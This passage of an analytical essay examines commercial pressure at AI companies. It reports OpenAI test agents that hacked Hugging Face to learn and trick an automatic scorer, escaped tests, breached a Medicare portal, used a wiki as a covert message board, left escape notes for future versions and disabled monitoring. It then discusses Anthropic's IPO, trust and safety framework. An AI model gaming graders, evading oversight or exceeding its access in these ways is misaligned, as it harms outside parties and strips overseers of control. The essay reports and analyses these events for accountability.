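On July 19, two days after OpenAI had asked Hugging Face about its data, OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to part of the company's own cloud systems. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

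OpenAI first thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems properly. By their account, the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. Some of the problems may have been impossible to solve honestly, and the hardest 22% made up 93% of the problems agents discussed on the message board.

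OpenAI also found that its training may have encouraged this behaviour. When an agent's tools did not work, it sometimes completed its task by exploiting a weakness in its environment, and the training system rewarded it for succeeding. Users' ratings had similarly rewarded flattery in GPT-4o. A company with no investors could make either mistake, so the agents' behaviour alone is not evidence of commercial pressure. OpenAI's supervision of the agents provides better evidence of that pressure.

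### Missed warnings

The June 27 alarm gave OpenAI its clearest chance to prevent the attack. Staff traced the suspicious activity to agents using the message board to move through the company's network, but decided they did not need to stop the test. The main attack began 11 days later. OpenAI has since admitted that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

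OpenAI's account is the main source for these missed warnings. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to July 13, so their report is independent evidence about the attack but not about the decisions in May and June.

There may have been other signs. In a letter to Altman, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues cited news reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's controls, apparently for future versions of itself. They also cited reports that someone or something had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests, and that OpenAI often ran several tests at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

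A company can have a financial reason to let such a test continue even if it understands the danger. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a pause would cost the company $2 million in lost time. Continuing carries a 5% chance of a break-in that does $100 million of damage, of which the company expects to pay $10 million. The company's expected loss from continuing is $0.5 million, so it saves money by taking the risk. The total expected loss is $5 million, so a pause would be better for society. If the company had to pay for all the damage, it would also have a financial reason to pause.

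The on-call staff probably made no such calculation. They may have thought a message board inside a test was harmless. But their employer's priorities can affect how much evidence they think they need before interrupting expensive work.

### Evidence of commercial pressure

The most direct evidence is in The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which Business Standard (2026) also ran. Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The two employees, who spoke anonymously, said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

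If the report is right, executives responded to a specific safety concern by citing a launch date. No public document about Cruise or the launch of GPT-4o records such an exchange. The concern was also relevant because OpenAI later did not notice that its agents were attacking another company.

It is less certain that the deadline caused the attack. The prototype that did most of the hacking was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so it had no launch date. The executives' answer could still have mattered if the same monitoring covered every test. But better monitoring would have helped only if someone responded to its alarms, and in June someone received an alarm and let the test continue.

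AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites five people familiar with the matter who said employees had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI companies' leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

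These employees worried mainly about spies or other outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology, not about its agents attacking someone else. Their complaints are therefore better evidence about the company's general priorities than about the tests. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security and is one of the most targeted organisations in the world. In August 2026, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. OpenAI evidently had engineers to spare for security but moved them only after the attack.

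Some of the same habits put customers' data at risk. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, 2026), in a longer summary of the *Times* article, described a flaw that researchers at the Objective-See Foundation reported in September. The flaw could have let someone who had already broken into a ChatGPT user's device read all of that user's private chats. OpenAI did not process the report until one of the researchers contacted friends at the company and its head of information security. It then fixed the flaw, paid the team $500 and acknowledged the problem in its release notes without giving details. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes all security reports seriously and acts on them immediately.

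This evidence points to competition and launch schedules more than to investors. Reuters notes that extra security could complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned IPOs, but it does not report that any investor asked OpenAI to hurry. A launch date can matter to investors, who may pay more for a company whose latest model leads the market, but it can also matter to a company that doesn't need outside money and fears losing customers to Google.

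Similar incidents at other companies support that reading. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside computers, and neither Google nor Meta depends on venture capital. However, OpenAI had the most known cases, and experts told the *Times* that some of them were the most disturbing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, blamed poor security and sloppy training at OpenAI, although he thought its competitors were not much better. OpenAI may also have more known cases because it looked harder or disclosed more.

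### People who never chose the product

Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials, hire outside investigators and advise its users to change their access tokens. When it first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, safeguards meant to protect the public blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Hugging Face had to run GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines instead. OpenAI had switched off similar safeguards for the agents that carried out the attack.

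These costs are an externality in the strict sense because they came from a test that Hugging Face had no part in and could not have avoided by choosing a safer supplier. OpenAI offered Hugging Face help with the investigation and access to its models for security work. OpenAI did not mention paying for the damage in its first statement.

During the attack, the agents also used accounts belonging to outsiders on four other services, and OpenAI said it would notify the services' owners. According to Fortune (2026), outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had been using a German wiki as a message board. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a way around the deletions on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI.

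The researchers concluded that OpenAI employees had probably found the agents there and shut them down. If so, OpenAI knew that its agents were misusing someone else's website and apparently chose not to disclose it, which would be worse than missing an alarm. The moderators had spent time fighting what must have looked like persistent spam, and OpenAI could have explained it to them in one email.

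An Australian case had potentially more serious consequences. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

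How much blame OpenAI deserves for that delay depends on when it learned of the breach. If it discovered the breach only while reviewing old tests after the Hugging Face attack, the main failure was poor monitoring. If it knew in June or July, it left a government unable to check its own systems until September. In either case, Australians with records in the system could not protect themselves. They had not signed up for ChatGPT, and cancelling a subscription would not have helped them.

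OpenAI told the public about its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack one day after it found evidence against them, whereas Cruise took a month to give the federal regulator a written account of the dragging. But this comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and the police knew about it. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* raises the possibility that OpenAI confessed because it expected investigators to identify it anyway, and the question of how many similar incidents nobody has heard about.

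OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Some of the others may have been trivial, such as an agent that briefly reached the internet and did nothing there. Outsiders cannot judge this without a description of each incident, and California says that OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all of them.

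### The states' inquiries and California's suit

The 15 attorneys general who wrote to Altman on August 3 included those of Iowa, Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing and stop testing its models' advanced hacking abilities until it showed it could do so safely.

The last demand has a drawback, because a company that never tests these abilities may release a model without knowing how dangerous it is. Testing with safeguards on can also hide what a determined criminal could get the model to do. The attorneys general left room for controlled tests but did not specify what would count as adequate control.

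Alabama went further with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, which its attorney general announced on August 24 in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California opened its own investigation in early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) noted that Bonta had cleared OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier in return for commitments that included security measures. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16.

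California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI's business and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants. Bonta alleges that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety. He makes two legal claims, both under laws much older than the state's AI safety law, which did not prevent the attack.

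One claim uses the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says that while OpenAI was ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped, it assured customers and the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. To win on this point, the state has to show that these assurances were misleading, but not that a launch date or an investor was the reason.

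The other claim is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone whose computer is connected to the internet. This claim suits people harmed by an externality, because it concerns danger to the public rather than a company's promises to its customers. OpenAI can reply that it has since strengthened its controls. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta cites a later OpenAI report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

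Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also asks for the return of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control and held both defendants responsible for each, they would owe $400,000, less than Cruise's criminal fine. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million customers OpenAI had misled, the total would be $5 billion. A court order could matter more than the smaller sum because it could stop OpenAI from running certain tests, much as Cruise had to stop running robotaxis when it lost its permit.

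Pusateri answered that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, but Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

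Pusateri is right that other laboratories have had similar incidents, which weakens the idea that OpenAI's culture alone explains the attack. Those incidents are a weaker defence against the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI promised and knew. A shared problem may also call for more regulation, because a company that pays for stricter tests will fall behind rivals that do not. But the risk of falling behind does not explain why OpenAI's staff let the test continue after June 27.

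### OpenAI's slowdown and postponed IPO

OpenAI made several decisions after the attack that cost it time, and probably money. The table sets them beside events outside the company.

| Date in 2026 | Outside events | OpenAI's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| July 16–21 | Hugging Face announces the attack and has told the police | Admits responsibility and tightens controls on its research |
| July 25–August 3 | Experts question whether OpenAI is following its own rules, and 15 attorneys general demand a halt to hacking tests | |
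| Mid-August | | Slows development and delays a model called Astra |
| August 24–early September | Alabama and California open investigations | |
| September 12 | | Rules out an IPO in 2026 |
| Late September | Engineers and researchers publish new findings about the attack | Pauses training of its most advanced models and decides not to release GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI adopted the first controls quickly. On July 21, before any attorney general had written to it, the company wrote that it was accepting them "at the cost of research velocity". But it acted only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. In May and June, when the warning signs were known mainly inside the company, OpenAI let the tests continue.

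On July 25, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that AI safety experts said the models might have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's own safety framework called for a temporary halt. According to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI announced the larger slowdown in the third week of August, about a month after the attack and the week before Alabama's subpoena. It had already received the letter from the 15 attorneys general.

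That order of events does not prove that officials forced OpenAI to slow down. The company needed time to find out what its agents had done, and its investigation uncovered new reasons for caution. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks while it strengthened its test environments and monitoring, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. If OpenAI had wanted only to improve its image, it could have announced new controls without pausing any training.

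OpenAI's decisions in late September are the best evidence that it was acting on its own concerns. It disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found earlier cases nobody had noticed. It then paused training of its most advanced models. On September 28 it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns. Executives had reportedly given two worried employees a different answer months earlier. However, OpenAI made this decision while several states were investigating it, and the day before the *Times* published its article about the ignored warnings.

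OpenAI may also have found it easier to slow down because its competitors were talking about doing the same. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models before Altman and Musk backed the idea. In the two-company game, a company that tests earns more if its rival tests too. But the slowdown was limited. By November OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it among the best models available.

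The postponed IPO is harder to interpret. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported an interview in which Altman ruled out a 2026 listing. He said that OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend), and on how the industry and governments could work together. He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public". *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that he denied that market conditions were the reason.

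If safety was the main reason, Altman put it ahead of a share sale that would have raised a lot of money and made it easier for existing investors to cash out. But a delay could also have benefited those investors. Public fear of AI was rising at the time (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*), and state investigations could have lowered the share price. EconoTimes also reported that investors had shown less interest in OpenAI's private fundraising that autumn than the company had hoped.

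Whatever the reason, postponing the IPO may have made OpenAI safer, because its managers no longer had to prepare for a listing by the end of the year. But OpenAI continued to raise money privately, and if it listed in the first half of 2027, it would have to impress investors again within a few months.

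## Anthropic's trust and its stock market listing

OpenAI postponed its IPO, but its rival Anthropic went ahead with its own. Seven former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after the largest IPO on record. The company raised $81.3 billion in the IPO and another $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

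Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). Nine days later, its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*).

Anthropic's founders arranged for the new shareholders to have almost no say in running the company, so if the listing makes Anthropic hurry, the pressure will probably not come from shareholders' votes.

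### The trust and the seven directors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its IPO, describes five classes of shares that separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | Up to 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
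| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders choose the other three board members through their Class F share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Their combined stake is about 10% of the company, so their share of the general vote is five times their share of the profits. The trust is unusual, but founder control is common in technology, and 15 of the 31 US technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

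Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but its founders thought this was not enough because, as Anthropic has explained, that status does not make directors answerable to anyone except shareholders. The trust is supposed to fill that gap. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, so rushing or delaying a release does not affect them financially.

The trust has five seats. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026. The fifth seat fell vacant in August. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left it to become an Anthropic executive.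 The prospect of a senior job at the company gives trustees a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, though there is no evidence that this influenced Cuéllar.

Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees should have expertise, but none of the four trustees specializes in it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The trustees choose their successors, but the founders helped select the first trustees.

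The trust has also had little time to use its power. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous essay, reports that the trust had not replaced him by early October. This left three directors appointed by the trust and three others, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

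Investors who held preferred stock elected one of those three other directors. After the listing, the founders decide that seat too, through their share, so outside investors have less formal power over the board than before the IPO. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would make it hard for a new owner to replace the board quickly.

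### A dispute over delaying a model

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, described to NPR how the trust could lose an argument about safety. In his example, Anthropic has finished a very advanced model, and the trustees want a couple of months of extra tests, but the founders want to release it now.

The trustees cannot order the delay themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. They would have to persuade their four directors to outvote the other three. If the four sided with the founders, the trust could replace them.

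It is unclear whether Anthropic's board decides if a dangerous model can be released. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had not seen an explicit rule in the prospectus requiring executives to defer to the board on such a release. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has written authority to stop a release. Anthropic's board could presumably still dismiss executives who ignored it, but that would repeat the confrontation that OpenAI's board lost in 2023.

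The founders could respond more strongly by dissolving the trust. According to NPR, this takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority of the shareholders who can vote. Mowshowitz describes it slightly differently, saying the founders and employees can do it together. Tallarita also expects the founders to seek employees' support, and warns that the two groups could "neutralize" the trustees' control.

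Employees would have a financial reason to agree. NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million each, although long-serving employees surely have far more than recent recruits. If news of the delay lowered the share price by 5%, the average employee would lose about $2.2 million on paper. Each founder has a stake of more than $20 billion and would lose more than $1 billion. (The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so most of that loss would eventually fall on charities.)

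The trust's best protection is that all seven founders must agree to dissolve it. If each founder had an 80% chance of supporting dissolution and decided independently, the chance that all seven would agree would be only 21% (0.8^7 ≈ 0.21). But they would not decide independently, because they have worked together for years, two are siblings, and a founder who held out would be blocking the other six.

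Dissolving a trust over a two-month delay would also look terrible, and arranging the vote might take much of that time. I think the threat of a vote matters more than the vote itself. Trustees who expect to lose may object only when a danger is obvious to everyone, and by then the tests may come too late.

The founders could also want to delay a release that shareholders want. The structure works well in that case because it protects the founders from impatient investors. Anthropic warned buyers of its Class A shares that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote. They could sell their shares, but they could not replace Amodei with someone who would move faster. The public has less protection if the founders choose not to be careful.

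### How spending commitments create pressure

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (*Fortune*, November 2026). Quarterly growth slowed to about 47%, from about 144% in the second quarter. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

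Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When a company's value rises, those future shares are worth more, and the company records the increase as a loss even though it pays out no money.

The more important figure for safety is about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. This probably includes the $417 billion of leases that *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported from the October prospectus. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to pay for these commitments. According to Mowshowitz, the company had $131 billion on hand before the IPO. Even if it also kept all $107 billion from the two share sales, the two sums together would cover only about a quarter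 of the commitments.

Commitments like these make a delay more expensive. Suppose a hypothetical company expects annual revenue of $80 billion, computing costs of $60 billion and other costs of $10 billion, for a profit of $10 billion. It then postpones a model for safety reasons and loses 15% of its revenue.

| After the delay | Computing bought as needed | Computing under fixed contracts |
|---|---|---|
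| Revenue | 68 | 68 |
| Computing costs | 51 | 60 |
| Other costs | 10 | 10 |
| Profit or loss | +7 | −2 |

The delay is the same in both columns, but the company has a slightly worse year with flexible costs and loses money with fixed costs. Its managers can foresee that loss without hearing from any investor.

Anthropic had sensible reasons to sign long contracts. Its third-quarter loss shows how much computing power can cost when a company buys it at short notice, and a company that runs short may have to turn customers away. The commitments also look less alarming if growth continues, since another year of 47% growth per quarter would bring quarterly revenue to about $79 billion. But Anthropic has planned its spending around rapid growth, and it would have trouble paying its suppliers if growth stopped.

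Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's main partners, sell it computing power and own shares in it. Their Class N shares carry almost no votes, but they have influence because Anthropic depends on their servers, as OpenAI depended on Microsoft's in 2023. Whether either company would use that influence against a safety decision is unknown.

Investors supplied much of the money that made such large contracts possible, and they paid a share price based on high expected growth. But once Anthropic has signed the contracts, the pressure no longer depends on what investors want.

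### The rewritten safety framework

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and the third in February 2026. The two versions differ most on what happens when a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If the safeguards are not ready | Anthropic commits to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Anthropic plans a delay if it has a significant lead over its rivals and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant |
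| The effect of what rivals do | Only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state, could justify loosening the rules | Anthropic separates what it will do alone from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry |
| Reporting | Test results after release, where possible | Regular reports on the risks, with outside review in some cases, and public safety goals that are not binding |

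The old promise had an exception. In a footnote to the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones. The 2026 text made that exception the general approach, so Anthropic no longer has to stop when it is in a close race, which is when the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead. The same reasoning applies in the two-company game, in which a company earns the least if it tests and its rival does not. Anthropic had raised $30 billion less than two weeks before it published the new policy. I know of no public evidence that any investor asked for the change, and competition explains it well enough.

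One argument for the new version is that an honest account of what the company will do may be better than a promise it would break under pressure. The regular risk reports also give outsiders something specific to check. Still, customers and regulators who relied on the 2023 promise have learned that Anthropic can withdraw such a promise when it becomes expensive.

### Coxon's resignation and METR's review

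Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon warned that some people who develop AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. On the day of the IPO, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters. They wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction.

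One resignation is limited evidence about a company with thousands of employees, and Coxon's complaint was as much about the whole AI race as about Anthropic's part in it. But Coxon knew the company from the inside and quit two months before the IPO made many colleagues rich. Nolan also spoke to three former employees and two people familiar with the company, who said Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

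METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, provides more systematic evidence. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

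Safety that depends on models being weak ends when the models improve. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. In a separate report that Huamani describes, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. If both findings are right, Anthropic is quickly losing its main protection, the weakness of its models.

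The review also reflects well on Anthropic's openness to outside scrutiny. Anthropic showed METR examples that it had left out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was free to publish that conclusion a month before the IPO. Customers who read only the public version would have had too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

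Coxon's and METR's criticisms are evidence that Anthropic's precautions may be too weak for what it is building, but not that shareholders weakened them. Neither critic identified an investor who had asked for less caution.

### The dispute over military use

The clearest case of Anthropic giving up money for a principle came in February 2026, when it refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million and wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

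President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. Anthropic sued, and its finance chief told the court in March that the government's actions could cost the company several billion dollars of revenue that year.

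Anthropic had a lot to lose and could have avoided the trouble by agreeing. It was also planning for a time when it would need investors' confidence, and a public fight with the government would not obviously help it win that. Eight months later, Hoffman and colleagues still put "Trump risk" in their headline about the prospectus.

The refusal also benefited Anthropic. The publicity sent Claude to the top of Apple's chart of free apps, and a reputation for firmness may help the company attract customers and recruit researchers. Anthropic had also accepted most military uses and objected to only two. These facts don't make the refusal insincere, but they do mean that it probably hurt Anthropic less than the company had feared when it said no.

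Anthropic refused the Defense Department and rewrote its safety framework in February, before the trust's appointees first became a majority of the board in April. Both decisions are therefore better evidence about the founders than about the trust.

### Warnings to investors

Anthropic's prospectus includes 93 pages of risk factors, the dangers that a company must disclose to people who buy its shares. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said it could not be sure that its safeguards would work, or that it would correctly identify which abilities to restrict.

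But the warnings are only moderate evidence of candour. US law requires companies to disclose serious risks, and disclosure protects them from lawsuits by shareholders who later lose money. Anthropic could hardly have left out dangers that Amodei had been discussing in public for years. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly, to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible.

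The warnings also did not stop the largest IPO in history. Some critics suspect the warnings even help, because a company that describes a terrible danger can present itself as the responsible solution. A disclosure that drives customers away, such as prompt notice of a specific fault in Claude, would be a better test of Anthropic's candour. The risk factors are general warnings for shareholders, and customers cannot learn from them what has gone wrong with a product or who will pay for it.

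### Amodei's promise to pace development

Amodei responded to Coxon's resignation with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. The essay set out plans for coordination between companies and countries, and for independent evaluators who would work inside Anthropic and other laboratories. On the day of the IPO, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. Amodei added that the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

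This sounds closer to the 2023 framework than to the one Anthropic adopted in February 2026. The prospectus seems to promise less. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will bring in the evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot.

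The two are compatible if Anthropic is willing to stop for a specific model that fails its tests but unwilling to slow down overall while others keep going. In that case, Amodei's promise is real but narrower than it sounds, and Anthropic still decides for itself how much confidence is enough.

In an interview that day, Amodei compared recent progress to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200. Amodei said Anthropic would drive at 90 and use the rest of the advantage to build its models properly. By that comparison, the company is giving up more than half of its possible speed, which would be a large commercial sacrifice, but it is still going 50% faster than before. Whether the sacrifice or the increase matters more depends on whether 60 was already too fast.

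The spending commitments could make this promise harder to keep. During a delay, Anthropic's researchers can use the computing power it has already paid for to run safety tests, but those tests bring in no revenue, and Anthropic must still pay its suppliers' bills.

### Whether a careful company should compete

Anthropic defends its strategy by arguing that a careful company has more influence if it succeeds. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. By this argument, if Anthropic had stayed small, less careful companies would have built the same technology, and nobody would have shown them that safety can be good business. Amodei calls this approach a middle way between recklessness and leaving AI to authoritarian governments.

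There is some evidence that Anthropic's safety commitments influence its rivals. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were also asking companies for such rules, so it is hard to know how much Anthropic influenced the other two. Its influence can also weaken safety commitments, because a rival that copied Anthropic's promise to pause can now cite Anthropic's example when it drops its own.

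Critics reply that Anthropic's success speeds up the AI race. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) notes that within two weeks in June 2026, both companies published warnings about AI, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidential paperwork for an IPO. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". These researchers may be wrong, but they used to be Anthropic's natural allies.

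Ben Thompson, who writes about technology companies, argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. If the world is safer when Anthropic wins, almost anything that helps it win can seem responsible, including a faster release or a weaker promise. The founders could reason this way sincerely, which would make the mistake harder for them to notice.

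Anthropic's influence on laws is also in dispute. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with taking bold stands at substantial cost, but thinks a federal bill it drafted was not clearly better than no bill.

The disagreement is partly about what would happen if Anthropic slowed down alone. Its leaders think this would achieve little, because others would keep going. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone still reduces the risk by about a quarter as much as a common rule would. The model leaves out any influence over laws and rivals' habits that the slower company would lose, and this influence is the main thing Anthropic says it is protecting. If rivals do not become more careful as Anthropic grows, the case for competing with them gets much weaker.

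## Contracts, lawsuits, insurance and safety laws

The trustees and foundation directors at AI companies owe nothing to customers harmed by a product, who have to rely on a contract with the company or on the law. Contracts, lawsuits, insurance and safety laws can affect a company's decisions by changing who pays for a fault and how likely outsiders are to find out about it.

### What customers can claim now

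OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) limit what the company will owe an individual to $100 or what that person paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set the limit at $100 or six months' payments. Both companies offer their services "as is", meaning without a promise that they will work, and exclude liability for indirect losses such as lost income.

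Suppose a wedding photographer pays $200 a month for an AI subscription, which is the price of Anthropic's most expensive Max plan according to Beeble's *Why Anthropic faces a class action lawsuit*. After a year, the photographer asks an AI agent to tidy a hard disk, and it deletes a couple's wedding pictures. The photographer has to pay the couple $15,000, but could claim at most six months' payments, or $1,200, from Anthropic. The limit at OpenAI would be $2,400 for a subscription at the same price. Someone with a free account could claim at most $100 from either company.

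The photographer might get even less, because OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for what their agents do and for supervising them. OpenAI had failed to supervise its own agents that summer, even though it had far more expertise than the photographer.

Businesses get somewhat better terms. The table includes indemnities, which are promises to pay someone else's legal costs and damages, and arbitration, in which a private decision-maker settles a dispute instead of a court.

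| | OpenAI, individuals | Anthropic, individuals | OpenAI, businesses | Anthropic, businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on claims | 12 months' payments or $100 | Six months' payments or $100 | 12 months' payments | 12 months' payments |
| Exceptions in the contract | None | None | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities | Indemnities |
| Where disputes go | Arbitration, unless the customer opts out within 30 days | Courts in San Francisco | Arbitration | Arbitration |
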